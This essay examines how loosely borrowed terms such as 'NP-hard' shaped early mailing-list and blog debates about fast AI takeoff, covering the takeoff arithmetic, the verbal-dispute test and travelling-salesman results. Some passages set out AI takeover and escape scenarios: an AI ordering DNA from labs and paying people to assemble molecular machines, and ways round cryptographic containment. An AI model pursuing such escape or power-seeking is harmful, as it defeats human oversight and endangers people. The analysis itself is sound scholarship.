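# How loose borrowing of technical vocabulary shaped early debates about AI risk

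## The forums, the borrowed terms and the test for a verbal dispute

Much of the early argument about the dangers of advanced AI took place on mailing lists and blogs, from the mid-1990s to about 2010. A small group of writers asked whether a machine could go from human-level ability to something far beyond it in a very short time, and what would happen to people if it did. They took much of their vocabulary from computer science, economics and decision theory, including "NP-hard", "complexity", "optimization", "recursion" and "utility". Each of these terms has a definition in its original field, and the theorems about it hold only under stated conditions, which the writers often left out. As a result, when two people contradict each other in the old posts, it is often unclear whether they expect different things from AI or only use a word differently.

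### Where the arguments took place

The first of these forums was the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 or 1992 as the discussion list of the Extropy Institute, a group of transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the ordinary limits of the mind. Max More, who started the institute with another graduate student, recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that they had no money. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable edition of the old messages, lists among the members the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who all worked on cryptography and digital money. It also lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was a self-taught teenager when the public archive begins. *A double feature on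 the extropians*, which draws on the messages from 1996, expresses surprise at how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk was already there.

Yudkowsky then took the subject to narrower lists. *LIST: Singularitarians* described one that opened in March 1999 for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, their word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, as fast as possible. Its rules excluded general debate about the Singularity. SL4, which followed in the early 2000s, allowed debate under a moderator. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and added that it usually preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. That preference was probably good for the level of conversation but bad for the vocabulary, because defining technical terms is among the most basic topics.

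The blog Overcoming Bias opened in 2006, with Hanson and Yudkowsky among its writers. In late 2008 the two argued there at length about how suddenly AI would arrive, and according to a LessWrong guide to the debate, they repeated it in person in June 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which describes Hanson as an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and Yudkowsky as a research fellow at the institute.

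LessWrong, a community blog, opened in 2009. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, recommended it to an older philosophical list because readers voted on posts and comments, the threads were easy to follow, and members held each other to fairly strict standards of clarity and logic. New members also had to know the basics of probability, cognitive bias and related subjects before they posted, and especially before they started arguments. The assigned reading was the Sequences, a long series of posts by Yudkowsky, who was a party to the debate. The Sequences were the closest thing the community had to a textbook.

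None of these forums had peer review. Subscribers received each message as soon as its author sent it, the moderators of SL4 enforced relevance, and votes on LessWrong recorded what other members liked. No university taught a course on the subject and no journal specialised in it, so no referee from complexity theory or economics checked how writers used terms from those fields. Many participants had expertise, but in different fields, so an economist and a programmer could both confidently write "optimization" and mean different things.

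### What the arguments were about

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, made an early version of the case in six lines. He argued that computers double in power every eighteen months, and that once computers do the research, they double every eighteen *subjective* months, as the machine researchers experience them. Computing power therefore goes to infinity three years after computers match human researchers.

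The three years are the sum of ever-shorter doubling times, the first of which is eighteen months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take nine months on the calendar, the next take four and a half, and 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36. Yudkowsky put the human brain at $10^{17}$ operations per second and the computers of the day at $10^{12}$, a gap of between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about twenty-five years. Adding the three years gives the message's date of "approximately 2025". Yudkowsky, then a teenager, also told the recipient that the arguments were "actually totally implausible", so he should not be held to the date, but the form of the argument lasted.

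Nine years later the argument was still circulating on SL4, where Mikko Särelä (2005), in *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI*, criticized its weakest step. The sum works only if each generation of chips is about as hard to design as the one before. Särelä pointed out that the steady doubling of chip power had taken exponentially growing amounts of computer time and "much, much more brainpower". Suppose each generation needs $c$ times as much design work as the last. Then generation $k$ takes $18 \cdot (c/2)^k$ months, counting from zero. With $c = 1$, the total is Yudkowsky's three years to infinity, and with $c = 1.5$ it is six years. With $c = 2$, there is no acceleration, and the doublings keep arriving every eighteen months. Särelä said that this objection applied only to the hardware argument.

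Yudkowsky's main argument soon stopped depending on chips. It concerned a **seed AI**, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to understand and improve its own design. Such a system could rewrite its own software without waiting for a factory to make new chips. In the same SL4 thread, Chris Paget suggested that an AI might optimise itself so well that it could work within any limits on its computing power. A **fast takeoff**, which the participants also called a hard takeoff or "FOOM", would be a seed AI's rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability within days to months.

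The other half of the question was whether such a machine would be safe. People on SL4 used "UFAI", short for unfriendly AI, to mean an AI whose goals would lead it to harm people. Phil Goetz, whom Paget was answering, described the fear that such AIs would "outthink us, and … do so quickly". Speed alone doesn't determine safety, since a fast takeoff could in principle end well and a slow one badly, but a fast takeoff would leave nobody time to notice and correct a mistake in the machine's goals.

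### Three ways to borrow a term

A writer can take a technical term out of its field in at least three ways, and they go wrong differently.

Sometimes a writer cites a theorem but leaves out its conditions. For example, someone might argue that because sorting *n* items takes at least about *n* log *n* steps, the post office can never sort letters faster than that. The theorem is correct, but it covers only methods that find the order by comparing items two at a time. A clerk who reads the postcode and drops each letter into a pigeonhole doesn't compare letters with each other, so the limit does not apply. A reader can check a claim like this by looking up the theorem's conditions and seeing whether the case meets them.

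A writer can also keep a technical term but change its definition, as in "By energy I mean a team's enthusiasm, and since energy is conserved, one team's gain must be another's loss." Anyone is free to redefine a word, but it is a mistake to keep using results proved about the old meaning. Yudkowsky's February 2008 posts on the misuse of words, which a LessWrong page summarises, describe the similar mistake of arguing from a definition while relying on connotations it leaves out. His example is the invented word "wiggin", which is defined as a person with green eyes and black hair but also suggests a criminal. Someone shows that a person fits the definition, then warns everyone that the person might steal the silverware.

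The term can also serve as a figure of speech for a mechanism. Someone who says "The committee is in an infinite loop" means that each new draft goes back to the members whose objections led to the previous one, and that this will continue. The claim may well be true, but computer science provides no evidence for it. Särelä acknowledged writing this way. After a sentence about an AI "enhancing itself and its interpretation and decision making algorithms", Särelä added a note that the terms were "not exact but descriptive". Loose words do little damage when the author flags them. More often the reader has to guess how a term is meant, and a single sentence can belong to two of these groups at once.

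AI researchers had known about the problem for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) wrote that the field had always been "on the border of crackpottery", and set out to ridicule some of the habits that kept it there. One was the way programmers named their programs. If a programmer calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, everyone who reads the code, starting with the programmer, assumes that the program understands, which is what it was meant to demonstrate. In a passage that the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, who summarised the essay some thirty years later, notes that McDermott admitted to the same mistakes. He ended the essay by expressing faith that other fields had equally bad faults.

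After one of McDermott's programmers renames UNDERSTAND, anybody can still run the code and see what it does. The people on the mailing lists were worse placed in this respect, because nobody on SL4 had a seed AI to run. Without the impressive word, all they had was what the writer expected to happen.

### Barring the word

*Taboo Your Words*, which Yudkowsky published in February 2008, proposes testing whether a dispute is verbal by having both sides restate their claims without the disputed word. The title comes from a party game in which players must describe a thing without using its name or the obvious related words. In the post, Albert holds that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry holds that it does not. When neither may use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations, Barry says that it causes no auditory experience, and they have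 nothing left to argue about. If instead Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to live, they will still disagree whichever words they give up.

The test also reveals false agreement. Yudkowsky guessed that if a roomful of futurists were asked whether they expected "Artificial Intelligence" within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate each other on the consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see, without using that phrase or words like "computers" or "think", they might describe quite different things.

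The philosopher David Chalmers describes a more careful version, the method of elimination, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). When two people disagree over a sentence and someone suspects that one word in it is to blame, they stop using that word and look for another sentence that they disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if settling it either way would lead two reasonable people to agree on the original sentence. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise, it was probably about the word. People who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop "murderer" and still disagree about what Simpson did with a knife. People who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet would have a much harder time finding a remaining disagreement. For disputes about what something really is, Chalmers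 suggests giving each side's definition its own label, such as freedom₁ and freedom₂, and asking whether the two sides disagree about anything that involves either one.

A **verbal dispute** is a disagreement that disappears once both sides restate their claims without the contested word. A **real dispute** survives the restatement, because the sides expect different things to happen. Many disputes are a mixture. Chalmers stresses that the verdict applies to a particular pair of people, since the same sentence can be a verbal matter between one pair and a real one between another. Särelä's disagreement with the hardware argument was real, because even without "singularity", "takeoff" and every other term of art, one side still expects each generation of chips to arrive in half the time of the last and the other does not.

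The discussion that followed Dai's 2010 message includes good examples of the other outcomes. Bruno Marchal defined intelligence as the capacity for introspection and concluded that the singularity "belongs to the past", because logicians had already described machines with that capacity. His conclusion doesn't contradict any forecast about faster and more capable machines, although it sounds as if it does.

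A poster called Skeletori argued that self-improvement is a hard search problem with diminishing returns, and that nothing known could cause a "runaway". Jason Resch answered that the process would not look like a runaway to those taking part in it. If half of humanity moved into computers that ran their minds a million times faster, one day for the other half would be 2,700 years for them, and only the people left behind would see intelligence run away. Skeletori agreed with everything in the reply, admitted to having not "until now understood" the term, and added that a large acceleration in the pace of events was quite believable. So the dispute over "runaway" was verbal. But the argument about diminishing returns was a claim about the world, and fast-running minds do not refute it. Skeletori's reply did not return to that argument, apart from a remark that an exponential increase in intelligence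 would first need a way of measuring intelligence. Daniel Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do is to declare it over. Calling a partly verbal dispute merely verbal therefore risks ending it before the substantive disagreement is resolved.

Chalmers offers the test as a heuristic rather than a mechanical procedure, because its users must already be able to recognise clear cases of verbal and non-verbal disputes. The test also fails when barring a word leaves people no way to state their disagreement. If a language's only moral term were "good", people who disagreed about what was good would still disagree after the word was barred, but they could no longer say so. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English, but insisting on *expectations* is least reliable for moral terms. Two people could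 predict the same future in every detail and disagree about whether to call it safe, because only one of them would be content to live in it.

A commenter on *Taboo Your Words*, NickiH, noticed that Yudkowsky's description of baseball without its usual terms also fits rounders, a British game. Two people can carefully restate their claims, agree, and still be thinking of different games until something happens that one of them did not expect. This practical weakness matters more for arguments about the future, because a misunderstanding that would surface within minutes in a ball game could take decades to surface with a fast takeoff.

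### What survives of the record

Yudkowsky and Chalmers were both thinking of a conversation, where each party can object to a bad restatement of their view. Anyone applying the test to old emails has to restate the writers' views for them, using whatever messages survive.

Many of the Extropians list's messages survive. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a collection of 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or 256,000 messages over twenty years with the successor list included. The collection has gaps, though. The old list was at first for paying members, who were not allowed to copy its messages to anyone else. Max More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, wrote that there was no archive for the first five years and that a public one had begun only a couple of weeks earlier. When Yudkowsky (1999) found out,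 he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria in *Re: Nextropians*. More (1999) replied the same day that a private collection held "practically all of it", but those messages are still missing from the public archive. There is also a gap of about a year and a half between the old list's archive and its successor's, and most of the links in the old messages no longer work.

Message dates can also be wrong. The August 2000 index, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders had set their computer clocks wrong. Finding out who used a term first therefore requires checking the replies, not just sorting by date.

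Some arguments took place on several lists. When Bill Hibbard (2006) of the University of Wisconsin disputed Yudkowsky's claim to have found a general problem with training AI by supervised learning and reinforcement, he sent the message to SL4 and three other lists. Replies on the other lists might never have reached the SL4 archive. SL4 also had a live chat room, which its web page described as "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the list. A newcomer would have asked what a word meant there, and the list archive doesn't include those conversations. So if nobody corrected a loose use of a term on the list, people may not have minded it, or someone may have corrected it in the chat room or by private mail.

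## NP-hardness as an argument against runaway AI

The exact definition of "NP-hard" doesn't support the claim, made in these debates, that an AI trying to outthink humanity would soon get stuck. Proponents argued that most problems worth solving are NP-hard and that no amount of intelligence makes such problems easy. Some of them also had better arguments for the same view.

### What the terms mean

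The term "NP-hardness" comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need as problems get larger. In this field, a problem is an infinite collection of questions of the same form. One example is "Given a list of cities, the distances between them and a mileage limit, is there a round trip within the limit that visits every city once?" Each specific choice of cities, distances and limit is an **instance** of the problem.

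The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, defines **P** as the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, $n$. Doubling the input quadruples the time for a method that takes $n^2$ steps, while adding just one unit to the input doubles the time for an exponential method that takes $2^n$ steps. **NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the round-trip problem, the proof is the trip itself, since anyone can add up the distances and compare the total with the limit. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "not polynomial", and it includes everything in P.

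A problem is **NP-hard** if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, such as the round-trip problem, is **NP-complete**. Most computer scientists believe, but nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

NP-hardness describes how the effort grows in the worst case over a whole class of instances, and doesn't give the number of steps for any one of them. A program that prints the right answer solves a single instance immediately, so it makes no sense to call one instance NP-hard. Even for the whole class, the label is a rough guide to practical difficulty. Aaronson points out that for any realistic $n$, an exponential method that takes $1.0000001^n$ steps is faster than a polynomial one that takes $n^{1000}$.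 He adds that such cases are rare, and that polynomial time and practical speed usually go together. "Complexity" also has other meanings, and in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) Aaronson distinguishes his field from the study of complex systems.

### The travelling salesman

Finding the *shortest* round trip is called the travelling salesman problem, the usual example of an NP-hard problem. With $n$ cities there are $(n-1)!/2$ tours, because the starting point and direction do not matter. Ten cities have 181,440 tours and twenty have about $6 \times 10^{16}$. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would take a fraction of a millisecond for ten cities, about two years for twenty, and 140 trillion years for thirty.

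These numbers are less informative than they look, because they measure only the work of trying every possibility. Twenty playing cards have forty times as many possible orders as twenty cities have tours, yet a standard sorting method puts the cards in order with fewer than seventy comparisons. The travelling salesman problem also has a faster method, published by Michael Held and Richard Karp in 1962. It needs roughly $n^2 \cdot 2^n$ steps, which for twenty cities is about 400 million, or around a second of computing. The number of steps still grows exponentially, and the method is hopeless for a hundred cities.

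But that is what a guarantee covering every possible instance requires. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that people have exactly solved a travelling salesman instance with 85,900 "cities", which were points on a computer chip. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. They could know this without knowing the shortest tour because a separate calculation gives a lower bound on the length of any tour.

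Solvers do this by using the structure of the particular instance to rule out large families of tours at once, and by accepting a nearly optimal answer. Similar methods work on other NP-hard problems. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Rintanen on planning problems, which software can translate into satisfiability problems. In a satisfiability problem, the task is to determine whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that a long formula is true. One satellite-scheduling problem had almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and the planner found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

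NP-hardness does sometimes matter in practice. Aaronson thinks people's experience is biased, since nobody tries to solve the search problems that look hopeless. Many NP problems can't even be reasonably approximated in polynomial time unless P = NP, and cryptographers deliberately produce instances that nobody can solve by a shortcut. Concluding that an AI will get stuck therefore requires knowing which instances it will face, how good an answer it needs, and whether there is any structure to exploit.

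### From nanotechnology to SL4

An early version of the argument appeared on the internet newsgroup sci.nanotech. Offutt (1989), in *Swamping AI-based design with computational complexity*, discussed "active shields", hypothetical defences against nanomachines that copy themselves out of control. Other members expected AI to design the shields, since it might think a million times faster than people, or even $10^{50}$ times. Offutt replied that a randomly chosen million-city travelling salesman problem would take $10^{100000}$ supercomputers far more than a trillion years, and that designing a shield was clearly more complex.

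For methods guaranteed to find the shortest route, the figure is about right. Held and Karp's method would need more than $10^{301000}$ steps for a million cities. The argument's weak point is the step from the travelling salesman problem to shields. Proving that a problem is NP-hard requires showing that a fast solver for it could also be used to solve a problem already known to be NP-hard, but Offutt only compared how complicated the two problems seemed. The moderator, who signed as JoSH, added a correction to the same message, sixteen years before the SL4 thread. JoSH wrote that finding *the optimal* shield was surely intractable, but so was writing an optimal compiler or playing perfect chess, and people still wrote useful compilers and programs that played acceptable chess.

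Offutt had another, much better argument. A designer would have to know how nanomachines behave inside the human body, nobody had that knowledge, and getting it might take many years of experiments that no one would permit. If that is right, faster thinking doesn't help much, whether or not P equals NP.

In the August 2005 SL4 thread "Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI", Phil Goetz argued that thinking becomes more intelligent by adding a layer of abstraction or more knowledge, and that either one makes the computation needed for reasoning grow exponentially with the number of things reasoned about. (Goetz wrote that "tractability" increases exponentially, but the argument requires it to decrease.) Goetz concluded that people could guarantee their safety by giving an AI one or two orders of magnitude less computing power than a human has, because such an AI would outthink people only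 "very, very slowly", if at all.

No theorem shows that abstraction increases computation in this way, and it often reduces it. A traveller who first chooses which countries to cross, and then the roads within each, considers far fewer routes than one who compares every combination of roads. The exponential premise also weakens the proposed safeguard. If each further item doubles the work, a machine with a hundredth of the computing power can handle only about seven fewer items in the same time. Using the same method, it would take a hundred times as long on a problem of the same size, but that would be true even if the work did not grow exponentially.

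Chris Paget challenged the assumption about methods. Goetz's limit would hold only if the human brain got more than about 1% of what its hardware could theoretically deliver, and Paget asked how anyone would calculate that. Chess was already a narrow counterexample. Hertling (2014) writes in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* that chess programs on ordinary commercial hardware could beat the strongest human players from 2005, the year of the thread. If the brain performs $10^{17}$ operations per second, the figure Yudkowsky used in 1996, a desktop computer of that time had less than a millionth of a brain's computing power.

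Mikko Särelä then brought in NP-hardness, writing that Paget was assuming that many of the problems an AI needed to solve had tractable solutions. Särelä acknowledged that relatively few interesting problems provably take exponential time, but wrote that "a lot of interesting problems _are_ NP-hard to solve" and that an AI would have no "philosopher's stone" for calculating faster than is computationally possible.

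The message was more careful than its subject line. Särelä acknowledged that if the truly interesting problems have good approximation algorithms, then taking away an AI's computing power "does not really help that much". This qualification is essential, as the salesman results show. Särelä expected the important problems to be those of an AI improving its own algorithms, but the terms in that sentence were "not exact but descriptive". Särelä then asked how hard those problems are and did not answer. No answer was possible, because "an AI enhancing itself" isn't a defined class of instances, so it is neither NP-hard nor easy.

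Someone could make the argument more precise by naming NP-hard problems that an AI would face in redesigning its own software and hardware. A compiler that assigns values to a processor's fast memory slots faces a version of graph colouring, which is NP-hard, and many tasks in laying out and manufacturing circuits resemble the travelling salesman problem. But human engineers faced the same problems during the decades when chips kept doubling in power, and they found good enough approximations.

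Särelä's objection to the hardware argument, that each generation of chips takes more design work than the last, does not depend on NP-hardness. Särelä used the term "computational complexity", but "work" would have made the same point. Särelä also drew a more modest conclusion, that an AI would probably not double its rate of hardware improvement with every design cycle.

### Naam's seventy per cent

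The novelist Ramez Naam made a quantitative version of the argument in two guest posts on novelist Charlie Stross's blog around February 2014. Naam noted that chemists had trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but that simulating molecules was still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows as $N^2$, and Naam counted exact quantum simulation and some cases of protein folding as exponential. He wrote that if designing intelligence is also "an $N^2$ problem", an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, which he said was "not escape velocity".

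Naam's arithmetic is wrong. Suppose that a team of ability 1 has built an AI of ability 2, and that building a mind of ability $N$ takes $N^2$ units of work. The AI can do twice as much work as the team in the same time, so it should be able to build a mind $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the one the team built. That mind would have ability 2.83, which is 141% of the AI's own. One gets Naam's figure, about 70% of the AI's ability, only by multiplying the team's own ability by 1.41. But that assumes that the team could build nothing better than itself, when by hypothesis it built something twice as good. Gwern also points out that the AI could produce a successor as intelligent as itself by making a copy.

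Naam's follow-up post had a more sensible model, which defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumed that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. A reader, Paul Baumbart, tried several assumptions about difficulty in a spreadsheet, and Naam reported that with almost any non-linear difficulty, the growth levelled off. A small model does the same if every round of design lasts equally long, difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence being designed, and each AI designs its successor from scratch. The intelligence levels are then 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, approaching 4. But if each AI can build on the work that went into its own design, and has to supply only the extra, the levels are 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8, and they keep rising by nearly 2 a round without limit. With the same difficulty, the outcome depends on whether research accumulates, and no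 result in complexity theory bears on that.

Complexity theory gives little reason to fear "$N^2$", because it is a polynomial, and problems solvable in polynomial time count as tractable. In the chemistry example, $N$ is the size of the input, such as the number of particles, whereas in the analogy it is the intelligence of the product, and the "steps" are the labour of whoever designs it. Naam's claim was about returns to research. He argued that each further gain in ability takes more work than the previous one, perhaps so much more that growth stalls. That claim is important and might be true, but the difficulty of simulating molecules is poor evidence for it.

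The fiction writer William Hertling thought the Singularity was closer than Naam did, but he agreed that there would be no hard takeoff and added a different kind of reason. Suppose the first AI wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each needs ten hours of training and two hours of testing. Trying them one after another would take 1.4 years, and the AI couldn't run many tests at once if it needs 10,000 computers to run one copy of itself. Someone who disagrees can say which number is wrong, for instance by arguing that a good researcher would try fifty of the ideas rather than a thousand, or that most of them could be tested on a small model first. To dispute "designing intelligence is an $N^2$ problem" in this way, they would first have to ask what $N$ was.

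### The replies of Gwern and Aaronson

Gwern's essay reconstructs the unstated steps that lead from complexity theory to the conclusion that AI will have little effect, and objects to each in turn. The first step is the premise that most of what an intelligent agent has to do is NP-hard or worse. Gwern answers that hardness proofs usually concern exact, general solutions in the worst case, and that one can give up any of those requirements. One can also change the task. For example, a warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can mark the floor with white lines or barcodes.

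The next premise is that even the best agent can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals can. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two programs in the same class can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude, and a powerful agent can also acquire more hardware. How much this helps depends on the problem. If running time grows as the square of the problem's size, a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle instances about thirty times as large, which is far more than slightly larger. If each added item doubles the running time, it can handle only ten more items. Gwern's objection about speed is therefore weak in the exponential case, where the reply has to rely on approximation and on avoiding the problem.

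The argument also assumes that a slightly better solution brings only a slightly better result. Gwern's counterexamples are mostly competitions. A shipping company that saves another 1–2% on its routes gains a major advantage, because its profit margin may be only a few per cent of revenue. Small advantages also accumulate. From the ratings of the 2016 chess engine Komodo and of Magnus Carlsen at his peak, Gwern calculates that Komodo would win about 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches. Finally, anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of an AI as capable as a person, which could transform society even if no copy is better than a human at any NP-hard problem.

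These replies defeat the argument as a proof, since a proof fails if any step fails, but they are weaker support for the opposite conclusion. A small edge can win chess matches, which is good evidence that a somewhat superhuman AI could matter a great deal but almost no evidence about how quickly it could make a better one. Gwern accepts that returns diminish. A human has 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and each additional neuron presumably contributed less than those before it, but humans still came to control the Earth. Gwern concludes that deriving limits on AI from limits on computation would require a far more detailed analysis, one that connects algorithms to abilities and abilities to consequences.

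Aaronson objects more briefly that if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all classical digital computers, and plausibly to human brains too, so it can't favour one over the other. To defeat humanity, robots would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with rules of thumb that were imperfect but better than the ones people inherited from evolution. This is hard to answer, because anyone who uses P ≠ NP to argue that machines can't pull far ahead of people must also claim that people are already close to the limit, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not show how close they are.

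### Hard problems and present-day AI

People still make this argument. Keith Adams, an investor who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, made it in 2025 in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams complains that people who worry about superintelligence reason from a word with no technical definition, and he recommends hardness, which has settled theorems behind it. He argues that hard problems surround any AI, and that engineers could also use them to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape".

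The essay's complaint about "intelligence" is fair, but it then uses "NP-hard" without the conditions that define the term. Adams's examples of hard problems include the travelling salesman problem and satisfiability, yet engineers routinely solve large instances of both. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a list of short claims on LessWrong, points out that if P ≠ NP, not even a superintelligence can have a deterministic algorithm that solves arbitrary instances of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. It may still be able to solve a given instance in some other way, or avoid having to solve it.

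Cryptography is the best case for Adams, because codes are designed to be hard to break. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that some codes may defeat even a superintelligence, but asks how that would help the owner of a bitcoin wallet if the AI could take the owner and the computer apart atom by atom. Gwern lists less exotic methods, which Edward Snowden's leaks attributed to the US National Security Agency. They included intercepting computers in the post to implant hardware, obtaining private keys by legal orders or by breaking in, and tapping the cables between data centres. None of these methods requires solving the hard problem behind the code, and such problems can contain an AI only if every means of escape requires solving one.

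Nathan Myhrvold, the former chief technology officer of Microsoft, had used hardness to reassure people who work on difficult mathematical problems. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he argued that computers will never find certain problems easy and may never solve some of them at all, so for now the people who make progress on them "need never fear for lack of work". He also noted in that passage that programs already play chess and Go at superhuman levels. Go on boards of unlimited size is at least as hard as anything in NP, and probably harder, but people play on a 19-by-19 board and need only beat an opponent, not play perfectly.

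A good example from mathematics came in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that came out of work by the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point such as $(x, y, z)$ to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in $x$, $y$ and $z$. If a quantity calculated from the map, called the Jacobian determinant, is never zero, the map is invertible locally, meaning that points close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse everywhere. As Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes, the counterexample fitted into a single social media post.

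Finding a counterexample of this kind is the sort of search that NP describes. One is easy to check by calculating the determinant, seeing that it is constant, and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their computer-checked verification to 20 July, the day of the announcement. Finding one is much harder, because three polynomials of degree five in three variables have 168 coefficients between them, and even if each coefficient could be only −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{80}$ maps to try. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this one was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. He also wrote that it "appears like a massive miracle", a line quoted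 in *Brute intelligence*.

The AI refuted a conjecture mathematicians cared about by finding a counterexample, which humans had failed to do for decades. This didn't require P to equal NP, because one counterexample was enough, and the AI could find it without a fast method for every search of the same form. A machine can evidently get well ahead of people on an important problem of this type without violating any known or suspected limit on computation. However, one counterexample is only slight evidence about how fast AI improves itself.

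### The dispute without "NP-hard"

Most of the disagreement between Goetz and Paget remains without the term "NP-hardness". One expects that a machine with a hundredth of a brain's computing power could not outthink a person, and the other thinks that it might, with better software. The term added little to this dispute except the impression that a theorem supported one side.

Naam and Gwern disagree partly about what "Singularity" means, so they could accept the same growth curve and still disagree about whether to call it one. Naam's test was "escape velocity", growth that keeps going. Gwern says that growth need not keep going and that what matters is whether improvement stops above the human level. In the small model where ability levels off at 4, there is no runaway growth, so Naam could say that there was no Singularity. But the process ends with a machine four times as able at AI research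 as the entire team that began it, which is enough for Gwern.

Whether AI progress runs away depends on whether each gain in ability helps with the next by more than the difficulty increases, and on how long each round of improvement takes. Recent writers can discuss this without mentioning complexity classes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers cases in which the intelligence of successive systems explodes, cases in which progress speeds up by some multiple, and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. P ≠ NP is compatible with all of them, so it gives very little reason to rule out a faster takeoff. P = NP could give people a reason to expect one, provided that someone found an algorithm that was fast in practice. Särelä noticed in 2005 that an AI which discovered such an algorithm first could do things much faster than anyone expected, and Aaronson agrees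 that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising, though it wouldn't guarantee one.

The sceptics would have done better to argue that there was little room for improvement. No intelligence can shorten the 1.9-million-city world tour by more than 0.0474%, because the existing tour is already so good, not because the problem is NP-hard. If the designs of AI systems were that close to the best possible, self-improvement would soon stall whether or not P equals NP. Researchers have calculated a bound on how much the tour can still be improved, but nobody has calculated one for minds.

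## Protein folding and the claim that nature solves no NP-hard problem

Särelä never named an NP-hard problem that an AI would have to solve to become dangerous. Other critics named protein folding and could cite a published proof. Yudkowsky replied that folding could not be NP-hard, because proteins fold all the time and nature does not solve NP-hard problems. His reply misuses the term, but the criticism is also flawed, because the proof concerns a different task from the one the AI would face.

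A protein begins as a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds. As The Roots of Progress' *What is the “protein folding problem”?* explains, DNA encodes the order of the amino acids, and the chain then folds up. The folded shape determines what the protein can do, such as carrying oxygen in the blood or speeding up a particular chemical reaction.

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) brought folding into the debate with a scenario. An AI with little more than an internet connection works out which DNA sequences would produce proteins with the functions it needs. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, and persuades or pays someone to mix the deliveries. The proteins assemble into simple molecular machines, which build better ones. If this worked, the AI could gain physical power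 almost as fast as it gained intelligence, rather than having to work through experiments and factories at something like human speed. Critics answered that the plan would stall at the first step, because folding is NP-hard and extra computing power would bring smaller and smaller gains.

### What the 1998 proofs cover

In 1998, two groups of computer scientists proved that a simplified version of protein folding is NP-complete. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved it for chains on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues for chains on a two-dimensional one. Both used the hydrophobic-polar model, which replaces the twenty amino acids with two kinds: H, which avoids water, and P, which does not. A fold is a path along the grid that never visits the same point twice. Each pair of Hs that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain lowers the energy by one unit,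 so the lowest-energy fold has the most such pairs.

The chain HPPH has nine possible folds on a flat grid, because once the first link is in place, each of the other two can go straight on, left or right. Two of the folds bend the chain into three sides of a square and bring the Hs together, for an energy of −1. The other seven have an energy of zero. Anyone can check nine folds by hand, but a chain of a hundred units has around $10^{42}$.

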